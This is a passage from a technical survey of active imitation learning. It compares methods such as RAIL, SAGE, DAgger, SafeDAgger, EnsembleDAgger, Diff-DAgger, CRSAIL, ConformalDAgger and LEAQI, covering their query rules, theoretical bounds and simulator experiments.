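The result is a list of 50 policies, one for each step, which is impractical for long tasks and useless after step 50. RAIL (Reduction-based Active Imitation Learning) learns one policy for all steps. In each of H rounds, the simulator runs the policy from the previous round. The active learner then asks about states from any point in those runs until the new policy's average error on such states is at most ε.

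The early runs may differ greatly from the expert's, but they start in the same states, so the policy learns the right first action in the first round. In the second round, the runs usually reach the right second state, and the policy learns what to do there. Let P(t) be the probability that the policy from round t agrees with the expert throughout the first t steps. An average error of ε means at most Hε errors per run on average, so P(t) falls by at most Hε from one round to the next. After H rounds, the probability of any disagreement is at most H²ε. A disagreement lowers the score by at most H points, so the gap is at most H³ε.

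The extra factor of H makes the required error rate much stricter:

| Method, for H = 50 and g = 1 | Required error rate | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, one policy per step | 1/2,500 | 125,000 |
| Active forward training | 1/2,500 | 564 |
| RAIL | 1/125,000 | 847 |
| RAIL when choosing saves nothing | 1/125,000 | 6,250,000 |

The case in the last row could occur, because the logarithmic rate requires a finite disagreement coefficient in every round and nobody can check this in advance. Judah and colleagues left open whether another algorithm could offer the same savings with no risk of doing worse than demonstrations.

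In 2014 the best known guarantee for learning a single policy from demonstrations also required 125,000 labels. The later analysis by Foster and colleagues lowers this to about 2,500 state-action pairs, again leaving out constants and the size of the candidate set. This reduces RAIL's advantage from a factor of almost 150 to about three. On the same terms, STAGGER needs 50μ labels, so random selection has a better guarantee than RAIL when μ is below about 17.

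### RAIL-DW on four tasks

For their experiments, Judah and colleagues used a practical version, RAIL-DW (for "density-weighted"), which keeps all earlier labels and asks one question per round. It trains a committee of five linear policies, each on a different random resample of the labels so far, and runs each in the simulator. For every state in these runs, it multiplies the committee's disagreement by an estimate of how common such states are. The expert labels the state with the highest product, so an unusual state that only one policy reached is less likely to be chosen.

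The experts in these tests were programs, except in NETtalk, where the answers came from a labelled list of words. No person answered questions. The main comparison was with a learner that followed the expert's run from the start and asked for a label at every step.

| Task | What the policy does | RAIL-DW | Labels in order along the expert's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Pushes a cart left or right for 5,000 steps to balance a pole | Optimal after 30 to 35 queries | Close to optimal after 100 |
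| Bicycle | Steers and shifts the rider's weight for 1,000 steps | Best method; a 2014 version matched the expert after just over 50 queries | Worse |
| Wargus | Picks targets for one of five units in a battle game, with 5 training maps and 16 test maps | Kept improving | Improved for about 10 queries, then stopped |
| NETtalk | Assigns one of five stress marks to each letter of a word | Best method | Worse |

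The apparent saving of two thirds in cart-pole comes from a comparison with a weak baseline, which labels states in order. 100 such labels cover only the first 2 per cent of a 5,000-step run, where the pole is nearly upright. Picking states at random from the learner's own simulated runs is a better control. This did worse than RAIL-DW in cart-pole and the bicycle task, and the 2014 paper found the same in Wargus, so the choice of states did help. In cart-pole, the chosen states lay close to the line where the expert switches from pushing left to pushing right.

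The 2014 paper also added a simulated motorway, where a learner that ignored how common the states were did about as well as one that accounted for it. Almost any traffic situation there was useful to learn from. Accounting for how common states are matters most in tasks with many hopeless states, such as a fallen bicycle.

Another experiment in the same paper compared the practical version with ones closer to the algorithm in the proof. In the bicycle task, performance fell steadily as the number of queries per round rose from 1 to 100. With 100 per round, the whole first batch came from runs that soon crashed, and learning from it made the policy worse. Discarding the labels from earlier rounds, as the proof requires, also hurt performance. The guarantee therefore does not cover the version that worked best. With one query per round, the expert also has to wait for five policies to train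 and run before each new query.

### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

Judah and colleagues also tested an older method, confidence-based autonomy, which runs the current policy and asks only when the policy's confidence falls below a threshold. In cart-pole, confidence rose too early, so the method stopped asking and never reached the best performance. The method adjusts its threshold automatically, but Judah and colleagues found no adjustment rule that worked in all their tasks. Starting with more training data helped, but this required more of the labels the method is meant to save.

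In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) derived a threshold from the data instead. Their algorithm, SAGE, first handles single decisions. States arrive one at a time, and the learner's model gives each action a probability. The margin is the probability of the likeliest action minus that of the runner-up. The learner considers all candidate models that roughly fit the expert's earlier answers and calculates Δ, the largest difference between any of their predictions for this state and its own. In the simplest version, the learner asks the expert when the margin is at most 2Δ.

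For example, suppose the model gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "straight on" 0.3, a margin of 0.4. If Δ is 0.1, the true probability of "left" is at least 0.6, and the learner does not need to ask. If Δ is 0.25, "straight on" could be the likelier answer, so the learner asks. The expert's true model is very probably among the candidates, and if it is, the learner takes the expert's preferred action whenever it does not ask.

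The guarantee depends on how clear the expert's preferences are. Choose any margin m, and let T(m) be the number of states in which the expert's own margin is m or less. Leaving out constants and logarithms of the number of states, Sekhari and colleagues prove that

excess mistakes ≤ m T(m) + log B / m

queries ≤ T(m) + D log B / m²

Excess mistakes are those a learner makes beyond the number it would make if it knew the expert's model. As before, B is the number of candidates. D is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of states in which, for each state, some candidate nearly fits all the earlier states but is wrong about that one. For linear rules, D is roughly equal to the number of features, but for an arbitrary set of candidates it can be as high as B − 1.

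If the expert's margin is always above m, T(m) is zero and the number of queries stays bounded no matter how many states arrive. With log B = 10, D = 20 and m = 0.5, the bound is 800 queries. With m = 0.1, it is 20,000. When there are two actions, an expert at these margins gives the preferred answer 75 and 55 per cent of the time, respectively.

Sekhari and colleagues also proved that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. For any algorithm that makes few mistakes, there is some problem on which it needs a number of queries proportional to the star number divided by m², so a better rule for choosing which states to ask about cannot remove the difficulty with the 1,000 junctions.

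SAGE can also learn when the expert says only whether the proposed action was right. A "no" leaves several actions that could be right, so the learner sometimes has to try an action just to learn about it, and the bound on mistakes gets worse. Letting the learner ask about a second action without carrying it out removes most of this disadvantage.

### Whole runs and noisy experts

Halving fails badly if the expert makes a mistake, because one wrong answer about the middle gap makes the learner discard the half that contains the threshold. RAIL's proof also assumes that the expert always gives the same, correct action. SAGE allows for random mistakes. Sekhari and colleagues extended it to whole runs with RAVIOLI, which applies SAGE's rule at every step and uses a separate model for each step.

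The margin condition in RAVIOLI covers only the states that the expert would visit without slips. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a human driver, who may be sure what to do in ordinary traffic but not in a rare emergency. The learner may still visit states that the condition doesn't cover, but it leaves the expert's path only where the expert's margin is small or the learner's model is still badly wrong, and each departure can waste at most H queries.

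These departures make the bound much larger than for single decisions. With a clear margin on all the expert's states, the total loss over all runs is at most of order H² log B / m², and the number of queries is at most D times that. For H = 50, m = 0.5 and the earlier values for the rest, the bounds are about 100,000 points of loss and 2 million queries. Guaranteeing an average gap of 1 point would then take 100,000 runs, and the learner could still query 40 per cent of the 5 million states in them. The bound does limit queries over the learner's lifetime, but it is much too high to use for planning a person's time.

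When the expert is noisy, learning from demonstrations alone can again require exponentially more data than asking. Sekhari and colleagues constructed a task where it takes on the order of 2ᴴ recordings, or about 10¹⁵ for H = 50, even though the expert's margin is always above one quarter. Asking therefore still saves data when the expert makes random mistakes, though the learner needs more queries as the margin shrinks. But if the expert makes the same mistake every time, it counts as the preferred action in the theory, and the learner copies it.

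Sekhari and colleagues tested the method on cart-pole with a very small neural network. The method learned more slowly per run than DAgger but made far fewer queries. They also tried groups of two, three and five experts, each of which was reliable only when the cart was in one part of the track and acted at random elsewhere. Their learner did better than one that asked the same noisy experts at every step.

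However, the experiments did not use the exact rule from the proof. Calculating Δ means searching through all the candidate models, which is practical for linear models but not for most neural networks. Sekhari and colleagues instead used an approximation with a weight they set by hand. A weight of 1 mostly performed poorly, while larger weights gave results similar to one another. The same difficulty arises with uncertainty gates in deep networks.

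### Doing without a simulator

RAIL needs few labels only if it can draw on many simulated runs. An active learner typically looks through about as many unlabelled cases as a passive learner would label. In the example with 564 labels, active forward training would therefore need about 125,000 simulated runs. RAIL-DW needs fewer, but its five runs per query still add up to 875,000 steps for 35 queries in cart-pole. At 50 steps a second, a physical cart would take almost five hours, and someone would have to set the pole upright again after every failure. Judah and colleagues note that the simulator does not have to be exact, although the results depend on its accuracy. They left learning without a simulator to future work.

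RAVIOLI does not need a simulator, because it decides whether to ask about each state as it comes up. But this means it can't search a large pool of states for the best one to ask about. The expert also has to be available during the run, and the learner makes its mistakes on the real machine. The proof counts only queries, so the bound does not account for the expert's availability or the learner's mistakes.

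### When no candidate matches the expert

All the logarithmic savings so far assume that one of the candidate policies matches the expert. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, note that without this assumption (the "agnostic" setting), active learning still needs exponentially fewer labels for some problems but offers little or no improvement for others. Their algorithm needs at most about log B times as many queries as the best possible method for the problem, so it helps little when even the best method needs many.

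*Auditing* (2013) gives an example in which a learner needs many labels even if it chooses which cases to ask about. Each candidate rule says yes when all of d measurements lie within certain ranges. If even the best rule is wrong in a fraction η of cases, a learner that has to do nearly as well on every such problem needs on the order of d/η labels, whether or not it chooses them. With ten measurements and an unavoidable error of 1 per cent, this is on the order of 1,000 labels. The halving argument fails here because an answer that contradicts a rule no longer proves that the rule is a bad choice.

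RAIL's guarantee also weakens quickly as the best candidate's error rate rises. If that rate is ε* on the worst set of states RAIL might encounter, the bound on the gap becomes (ε* + ε)H³. For H = 50, an ε* of 0.001 adds 125 points to the bound, although a run is worth only 50.

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, prove a more useful bound for an algorithm called MFTPL-P. Like DAgger, it runs the current policy and asks the expert about randomly chosen states from those runs, but it trains differently. When no candidate policy fits the expert, the best compromise can change abruptly as new labels arrive. To make the changes smoother, MFTPL-P trains many policies, adds a few made-up examples with random actions to each one's data, and averages the results. The made-up examples have to come from a collection of states that covers everywhere the candidates might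 go.

One of the gap's two parts then shrinks as labels accumulate. Reducing that part to g takes on the order of μ²H²/g² labels, compared with H⁴/g² for BC. For H = 50, μ = 2 and g = 1, that is about 10,000 labels compared with 6.25 million, again leaving out constants and the terms for the candidate set, the number of actions and the coverage of the made-up states. The reduction comes from labelling the learner's own states when mistakes are easy to repair, not from choosing which of those states to label.

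The other part is μH times the best candidate's error rate on the states visited in training. If that candidate disagrees with the expert in 2 per cent of those states, this adds 2 points to the bound, and no number of queries can remove them.

Copying the expert can even lead to the wrong candidate policy. Li and Zhang construct a task that resembles a fork in the road. A driver who goes left loses 1 point in total. A driver who goes right loses nothing if they take an exit soon afterwards, and 1 point per step otherwise. Going right and exiting is best, but neither of the two candidate policies can take the exit. Training on the expert's answers favours the candidate that goes right, which loses 49 points in a 50-step run, while the other loses only 1. This happens even if training weights each mistake by the points that would be lost with the expert in control afterwards.

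Li and Zhang tested their method on the same four simulated robots as STAGGER, with 50 labels per round and ten repetitions. The proof again does not cover continuous actions. With 25 policies, MFTPL-P generally did better than DAgger and BC, especially when the learners' networks were too small to represent the expert. Li and Zhang acknowledge that MFTPL-P had an unfair advantage, because its made-up examples used states from ten earlier DAgger runs.

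A simpler version, Bootstrap-DAgger, does not need those states and trains each policy on a random resample of the labels. With five policies, it took about twice as long to run as DAgger and outperformed it in every test except Hopper with a full-sized network, where the two were about equal. To find out why, Li and Zhang swapped the two algorithms' datasets on Ant and Hopper. A single policy trained on Bootstrap-DAgger's data did about as well as the group of five, while a group trained on DAgger's data did no better than DAgger. The group helped by visiting more useful states, though the algorithm still picked its queries from them at random.

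## Simulations in which a program plays the expert

The exact selection rules in the proofs are impractical for most neural networks, so engineers use substitutes, such as the distance to the nearest labelled states or a second network that predicts mistakes. They have tested most of these substitutes in simulators, usually comparing them with DAgger.

### DAgger's own tests

Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, on a track that floats in space. The kart moved at a fixed speed and could fall off the edge at any point. The policy was a linear rule that computed a steering command from a 25 by 19 pixel image five times a second. A person supplied the right joystick position for each image, and each round added one lap of data.

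BC did not improve as the person recorded more laps. The laps were nearly all alike, and none showed how to recover from the learner's mistakes. BC might have done better with more varied recordings, but this test did not include them. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds (about 5,000 labels, at 1,000 a lap) and never fell after 15 (about 15,000 labels). If a person can steer along with the images at the game's own speed, 15,000 labels take about 50 minutes.

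In the second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program instead of a person. It could read the game's internal state and simulate what each combination of buttons would do. Each of the 20 rounds added 5,000 labels, for a total of 100,000. BC again stopped improving. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed how to get free after running into one, and the cloned Mario often stayed stuck. DAgger's policies learned to get free and travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of an average stage length of 4,200 to 4,300.

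Mario also got stuck under DAgger in the early rounds, and the planner then labelled many states from the same spot. Ross and colleagues suspect that this is why a gradual handover from expert to policy did slightly better here than an immediate one (3,030 against 2,980). Hanczor (2018), in *Improving Imitation Learning through Efficient Expert Querying*, proposed reducing such waste by retraining after fewer labels, so that the policy leaves its worst states sooner. In the bicycle experiment by Judah and colleagues, performance fell as the number of queries per round rose, which supports the idea.

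The third test was handwriting recognition, on a dataset of about 6,600 words. The policy read each word letter by letter, using its previous guess to help predict the next letter. The dataset already contained every correct letter, so no person had to supply labels. Accuracy was 82 per cent without the previous letter as an input, 83.6 per cent when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5 per cent with DAgger. Only 26 of the 154 inputs depended on the policy's own guess, so one error could not move the inputs far from the training data.

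The kart player was the only person who answered queries in these tests, and most later simulator studies used no human expert. For example, *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) used a rule-based driver.

### Predicting the policy's errors

Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, aims to ask only where the policy is about to differ from the expert. With π(s) for the policy's steering command in state s and π*(s) for the expert's, a state counts as unsafe if

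(π(s) − π*(s))² > τ

where τ is a threshold. Checking this directly would require the expert's answer, which is what the method tries to avoid. A second network therefore learns to predict from the camera image whether the difference will exceed the threshold. When it predicts that it will, the expert takes the wheel, and only those images join the training data. Both networks then train again. Zhang and Cho set τ to 0.0025, a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, which made about a fifth of the first training images unsafe.

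Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in TORCS, a racing simulator, with 40 other cars on each training track. SafeDAgger collected 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 labelled images in three rounds. DAgger collected up to 390,000 images per round, from which they drew random samples of the same three sizes. After the third round, the SafeDAgger policy drove perfectly for up to three laps on each of three tracks not used in training. The DAgger policy improved more slowly.

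Since both methods trained on 70,000 new labels, the images that SafeDAgger chose were more useful than random ones. But some of the advantage may have come from the expert rescuing the car during SafeDAgger's runs and not during DAgger's, which let SafeDAgger drive further before a crash. The 70,000 labels also exclude a separate set that Zhang and Cho collected to train the second network. They did not measure how many labels DAgger would have needed to match SafeDAgger, so the experiment does not show how many fewer SafeDAgger needs.

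The second network was also useful after training. A policy trained only on demonstrations completed all its test laps when the network could hand control to the expert. The expert drove 7 per cent of the time on empty roads and 11 per cent in traffic, and these shares fell as SafeDAgger's training went on.

A follow-up paper, *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bicer, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2020), shows that some of SafeDAgger's queries were still of little value. The researchers sorted unsafe driving into six classes by direction (left turn, right turn or straight) and speed (low or high). In each round, their version concentrated its queries on the classes in which the policy was weakest. Both methods made 3,200 queries to a rule-based expert, and fewer than 60 of the new version's were about straight driving. On three unseen tracks, the new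 version's commands were between 10 and 34 per cent closer to the expert's than SafeDAgger's were. This comparison does not show how often either car would leave the road.

### Disagreement among several networks

SafeDAgger's second network learns from errors the policy has already made, so it may not recognise a new kind of error. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) looked for unfamiliar states instead. They trained an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task. The networks give similar answers near the training data but tend to differ in states unlike those in the data. Their earlier version, *DropoutDAgger* (2017), obtained a range of answers from a single network trained with dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random.

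EnsembleDAgger lets the policy act only if two conditions hold:

σ² ≤ χ  and  ‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ

Here ā is the networks' average action, σ² is the variance of their actions, a* is the expert's action, and χ and τ are thresholds. The first condition is the doubt rule and the second is the discrepancy rule. Only the doubt rule can reduce the number of queries, because the discrepancy rule can't be checked without the expert's action. Menda and colleagues wanted to make training safer, and in their experiments the expert labelled every state. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which builds on this method, keeps the expert acting at every step so nobody has to decide when the expert should step in.

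On a simulated pendulum, Menda and colleagues set each rule to let the policy act in the same fraction of all possible states. The doubt rule let it act in states close to the labelled ones. The discrepancy rule also let it act in scattered states where it happened to agree with the expert, and many of these were dangerous. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they trained for seven rounds of up to 100 steps and repeated each setting 100 times. For the same loss of performance during training, the doubt rule, which uses the networks' disagreement, produced better policies than the discrepancy rule, which needs the expert to measure the policy's current error.

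The doubt rule has two weaknesses. Suppose that three of five networks steer left around an obstacle, at −0.5, and two steer right, at 0.5. The variance is 0.24, which exceeds all but the highest of the five values of χ tried on HalfCheetah, although every network has a workable plan. If all five networks have instead learned the same wrong command, the variance is zero and the rule does not query the expert. Menda and colleagues assumed that the expert mostly does the task one way and keeps away from danger, so that unfamiliar states are likely to be the risky ones. They acknowledged that the second assumption fails where the expert must often pass close to danger to reach the goal. They gave no method for choosing the thresholds.

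### The training loss as an alarm

Tasks with several good solutions became a bigger problem for ensembles as robots began to use diffusion policies. A diffusion policy generates a sequence of movements by starting with random numbers and removing noise from them in steps. During training, the computer adds noise to recorded movements, and the network learns to remove it. The network's error is called the diffusion loss. Such a policy can learn two different routes around an obstacle without averaging them into a collision. But if the diffusion policies in an ensemble choose different good routes, the ensemble counts their disagreement as uncertainty.

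Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, use the loss of a single policy as the alarm:

1. After training, the computer calculates the average loss for each recorded movement and usually takes the 99th percentile of these values as the threshold.
2. During a run, the policy generates its next movement. The computer adds many random samples of noise to this movement and measures how well the network can undo them.
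3. If the loss stays above the threshold for one or two steps in a row, depending on the task, the expert takes over and completes the task.

Both routes around the obstacle appear in the demonstrations, so both should have a low loss, while a movement unlike anything demonstrated in that situation should have a high loss.

To see whether the alarm predicted failure, Lee and colleagues trained policies that succeeded in roughly half their runs and ran each 100 times without help. An ideal alarm would sound in every failed run and in no successful one. These are the results for policies that worked from camera images:

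| Task | Diff-DAgger: alarms in failed runs | Diff-DAgger: alarms in successful runs | EnsembleDAgger: alarms in failed runs | EnsembleDAgger: alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88% | 23% | 81% | 69% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, one expert | 83% | 8% | 100% | 89% |
| Pushing the block, two experts | 100% | 48% | 29% | 10% |

The two experts in the last row were programs that tended to rotate the block in opposite directions. An ensemble missed 71 per cent of the failures in this case, although one might expect it to ask too often. Lee and colleagues suggest that the conflicting demonstrations made the ensemble's members disagree so much on the training data that the threshold, which was set from that data, was too high to detect real trouble. Diff-DAgger caught every failure, though it also called the expert in almost half of the successful runs. On a harder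 task, plugging in a charger, it caught 68 per cent of the failures.

Lee and colleagues then compared final policies trained on the same number of expert demonstrations, counting each takeover as one demonstration. With 100 demonstrations, Diff-DAgger plugged in the charger in 84 per cent of trials, BC in 49 per cent and EnsembleDAgger in 37 per cent. For pushing with two experts, the success rates were 79, 71 and 59 per cent respectively. EnsembleDAgger did worse than plain demonstrations in both cases, so poorly chosen queries can be worse than none.

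In two further tests, a person controlled a physical arm, and Diff-DAgger was compared only with BC. Diff-DAgger stacked cubes in 16 of 20 trials and loaded bread into a toaster in 19 of 20, while BC succeeded in 12 and 16. Twenty trials are too few to measure such differences precisely.

The single policy also saved computing time. In the pushing task, an update took about half an hour, compared with roughly four hours for the ensemble of five. Training on that task included about 20 updates, so a person working with the ensemble could spend days waiting.

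More recent work extends this approach to large pretrained policies. Many VLAs use flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network learns a velocity field that turns random noise into a movement. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) found that this field already provides a useful measure of uncertainty in a pretrained VLA. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) builds on a technique that considers many plausible values for a network's last-layer weights. It tracks the resulting spread through each step from noise to movement to estimate uncertainty without training an ensemble.

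### Distance from the labelled states

All the rules so far look at the policy's actions. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, look only at the state. Their method, CRSAIL, asks about a state if

d_K(s) > R

where d_K(s) is the distance from s to the K-th nearest state the expert has already labelled, and R is a threshold. They used K = 5 in the main tests. Five labelled states close by are enough to make a question unnecessary, while a single stray label is not. The policy completes its run alone, and the expert answers the selected questions afterwards in one batch.

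The threshold, R, comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the ranking of past scores to set limits for new ones. The first policy makes some practice runs without labels, and the computer sorts the resulting distances. The user chooses α, the fraction of states that should count as new, and R is set so that about that fraction of the distances exceed it. With 1,000 distances and α = 0.93, R is the 71st smallest, so almost every state counts as new at first. R stays fixed, but the share of queries falls as labels accumulate and the policy improves, because more of the states it visits lie close to labelled ones. Firouzkouhi and colleagues avoid recalculating R because that would keep the share of queries constant.

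A statistical guarantee links α to the query rate only if practice states and later states are interchangeable, and they no longer are once the policy changes. Firouzkouhi and colleagues acknowledge this and treat α as an adjustable parameter. On Pusher, a simulated arm that pushes a cylinder to a target, all runs with α at 0.91 or higher reached expert level, compared with about two thirds of runs at 0.5.

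The CRSAIL paper compares its method with three others on three tasks, using trained networks as experts. ThriftyDAgger combines an ensemble with an estimate of risk. The table shows the average number of queries over five runs, each starting with 1,000 labelled pairs. The first number is the queries made by the time the policy reached 95 per cent of the expert's score, and the second is the total when training ended.

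| Method | Double pendulum | Pusher | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 1,903 / 15,545 | 480 / 2,000 | 3,930 / 10,198 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 1,161 / 1,960 | 293 / 1,415 | 1,969 / 8,879 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 175 / 1,843 | 490 / 1,294 | 1,514 / 2,991 |
| CRSAIL | 164 / 254 | 260 / 708 | 1,821 / 2,928 |

The headline result, up to 96 per cent fewer queries than DAgger, compares total queries. On the double pendulum, DAgger made most of its queries after its policy was already good enough. Stopping at that point would have avoided 88 per cent of them without any query rule. Counting only queries made before the policy reached expert level, CRSAIL made 91 per cent fewer than DAgger on the double pendulum, 46 per cent fewer on Pusher and 54 per cent fewer on Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot.

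These percentages leave out the 1,000 pairs that every method received at the start. With those included, the expert supplied 1,164 labels for CRSAIL on the double pendulum and 2,903 for DAgger, about 2.5 times as many. On Pusher, the difference was only 15 per cent. The results varied a lot between runs, and on Pusher the gap between CRSAIL and EnsembleDAgger at expert level was much smaller than that variation.

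CRSAIL's ability to stop querying on its own is still valuable. Firouzkouhi and colleagues tested each policy in 100 extra runs after every training run to find out when it had reached expert level. That is easy in a simulator, but few people could do it with a physical robot.

Hopper was the hardest task for CRSAIL. The expert usually falls after a few hops, so its demonstrations include failures as well as good movement, and a state's distance from them is less informative. Averaged over the five starting dataset sizes, CRSAIL made 37 per cent as many queries as DAgger on Hopper, while ThriftyDAgger made 28 per cent. ThriftyDAgger had trouble on Pusher, where only one run in five reached expert level with the largest starting dataset.

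### An expert who changes the plan

A state can be familiar even though the right answer has changed. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), Zhao, Simmons and colleagues deal with this case. Their method, ConformalDAgger, places an interval around each action the policy proposes. Whenever the expert gives an answer, the computer adjusts the interval's half-width q:

q ← q + (γ/p)(e − α)

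Here e is 1 if the expert's action falls outside the interval and 0 otherwise, α is the target share of misses, γ sets the step size, and p is the probability of getting an answer at that step. With α at 0.1, a miss widens the interval by 0.9 units and a hit narrows it by 0.1, so nine hits cancel one miss. The robot becomes more likely to ask for help as the interval grows beyond a threshold.

In the simulated test, a robot carried a cup to a goal, and after several rounds the programmed expert switched to a different goal. Before the switch, the expert helped in about 20 per cent of steps. In the round when the goal changed, that share rose to about 60 per cent with ConformalDAgger but only about 30 per cent with EnsembleDAgger. All the networks in an ensemble are trained on the old answers, so their predictions can agree on the old goal. When the expert did not change, the methods performed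 about equally well, so ConformalDAgger responds faster to a new expert but does not generally save queries.

Part of this result depends on help the robot did not request. The simulated expert intervened at random in 20 per cent of steps, and those answers could reveal the change of goal. If nobody intervenes and the interval is narrow, the robot gets no new answers and cannot detect the change.

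The results also depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.03, both methods asked for help in 70 to 80 per cent of steps even before anything had changed. At 0.09, EnsembleDAgger did not detect the switch. ConformalDAgger still adapted at thresholds up to 0.15, but above that it could also fail to ask. Zhao and colleagues had picked 0.06 for both methods because it led to occasional questions in the first rounds. They later repeated the test with a person operating a physical arm that wiped a whiteboard. When the person changed from straight strokes to zigzags, ConformalDAgger asked for more help than EnsembleDAgger and learned a clearer zigzag.

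### What each signal detects

If a self-driving car passes a new billboard on a straight road, the camera image is unlike the training images, so a rule based on novelty may trigger a query even though the answer is "straight ahead". At a junction the car has passed many times, the same rule triggers no query, even if the policy has learned the wrong turn. A rule that predicts errors could trigger a query at the junction and not at the billboard, but only if its training data included similar errors.

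| Method | What it detects | When it may fail to ask | When it may ask needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | A predicted difference from the expert's action | The error is of a new kind | A different action would do as well |
| EnsembleDAgger | Disagreement among networks | All the networks share a mistake | The task has several good solutions |
| Diff-DAgger | A movement unlike those demonstrated in similar situations | A wrong movement resembles a demonstrated one | An unusual movement is harmless |
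| CRSAIL | A state far from the labelled ones | The state is familiar but the action is wrong | The state is new but easy |
| ConformalDAgger | Recent answers that differ from the policy's actions | The expert has given few recent answers | The expert's answers are noisy |

None of these signals measures how useful a question is, which depends on how much the answer would improve the policy and how serious a mistake would be in that state. They also need different amounts of preparation. CRSAIL requires a meaningful distance between states. This is easier to define for the 9 to 23 numbers that described its test tasks than for camera images, because two photographs of the same road in sun and rain can differ in almost every pixel.

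Every method has at least one threshold, and tuning it can use up some of the queries the method saves. Firouzkouhi and colleagues tried a range of settings for the competing methods on tasks those methods had not covered before, and chose α for CRSAIL from a similar search. The query counts exclude the labels used in these searches. A program can supply those labels without human effort, but a team that relies on a person may get only one attempt at tuning.

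### What a programmed expert hides

A program takes as long to label an easy state as a hard one. The 70,000 images that SafeDAgger selected amount to about 39 minutes of driving at 30 images a second, but a person who labeled them one at a time, at one second each, would need more than 19 hours. People cannot provide some labels at all. Each label in the Pusher task consists of seven joint commands, which nobody could work out from a picture of the arm.

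Programs may also have information that a person lacks. The Mario planner could look ahead by simulating the game, and the expert in TORCS knew the exact distances to the other cars. These programs' answers therefore stay reliable in the strange situations that a query rule picks out. People often struggle in such situations, so a rule that works well with a program could select the questions that a person answers worst.

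A simulated handover also takes no time, whereas a driver who suddenly has to take the wheel needs time to look up and understand the situation. Zhang and Cho tested part of this problem by training SafeDAgger's second network to predict errors one second ahead, and found a similar trend. They did not test whether a person could take over safely within that second.

Finally, most of these experts do the task in one consistent way. The clearest exception is the block-pushing test, in which two programs with opposite habits took turns. EnsembleDAgger caught every failure with one expert but missed most of them with two, although each program was consistent on its own. A human teacher may change habits from one day to the next, and a team of teachers will have several habits.

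## Tests on text, scheduling and language-model agents

In text and software tasks, a computer can restore any earlier point of a run with very little computation, whereas nobody can exactly undo a spilled cup or a crashed car. The expert can therefore answer long after the run has ended, and the policy can try again from the step where it went wrong. Many of these tasks also have discrete actions, such as choosing a label for a word or assigning a doctor to a patient, so a policy can match the expert exactly.

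### A free labeller and an expensive one

Many language-processing tasks consist of labelling every word in a sentence, for instance to mark the names of people and organisations. A policy that works from left to right uses its earlier labels as an input for the later ones, so each sentence is a short run with one decision per word. DAgger would ask a human annotator about every word. Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, added a second source of labels, a heuristic that costs nothing but is often wrong. For names, the heuristic is a program that looks up phrases in a list taken from Wikipedia. Their method, LEAQI (Learning to Query for Imitation), works like this:

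1. The policy labels a whole sentence.
2. For each word, the computer calculates the policy's certainty z, the margin between its two highest-scoring labels. It collects a training label with probability b/(b + z), where b is a setting. With b at 0.5, it always collects one when z is 0, half the time when z is 0.5, and one time in ten when z is 4.5.
3. If the computer is to collect a label, a difference classifier predicts whether the expert would disagree with the heuristic.
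4. If it predicts agreement, the heuristic's label goes into the training data. Otherwise the expert labels the word, and the comparison between the two labels becomes a training example for the difference classifier.
5. The policy and the difference classifier both retrain before the next sentence.

SafeDAgger's second network predicts where the policy will differ from the expert, while LEAQI's classifier predicts where the heuristic will differ from the expert. When LEAQI's classifier predicts that the heuristic will agree with the expert, the policy can learn from the heuristic's label for a word it finds difficult, without querying the expert.

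The danger is that the difference classifier will miss a disagreement. Suppose the name "Ellis" is not on the list, so the heuristic marks it as an ordinary word. If the classifier wrongly predicts that the expert would agree, the wrong label enters the training data and the expert never sees it. The classifier also gets no evidence of its mistake, so it may repeat it indefinitely.

Brantley and colleagues borrowed a solution from a problem known as apple tasting, in which the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to bite it. Someone who never bites the apples that look bad cannot discover that some of them are good. LEAQI therefore sometimes asks the expert even when the classifier predicts agreement, with probability

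√((m + 1)/t)

where t is the number of times the expert has already checked this particular heuristic label and m is the number of times the classifier's prediction was wrong. After 400 checks with 3 errors, the probability is 10 per cent. With 35 errors it would be 30 per cent. LEAQI checks very common labels more often than the formula requires, because a heuristic that marks nearly every word as "not a name" is usually right, and its few errors are the names it was supposed to find. The classifier also starts out by predicting disagreement everywhere, so most of its mistakes cost an unnecessary query and leave the training data correct.

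### Names, key phrases and Greek grammar

Brantley and colleagues tested LEAQI on three tasks, with a program in the role of the annotator. In a full pass through the data, DAgger makes one query per word:

| Task | Possible labels | Queries by DAgger in a full pass | Quality of the heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in English news | 5 | about 217,000 | 88% of the names it marks are right, but it finds only 27% of them |
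| Key phrases in English scientific papers | 2 | about 74,000 | 20% of the phrases it marks are right, and it finds 44% of them |
| Parts of speech in modern Greek | 17 | about 42,000 | It covers 10% of words and gets 67% of those right |

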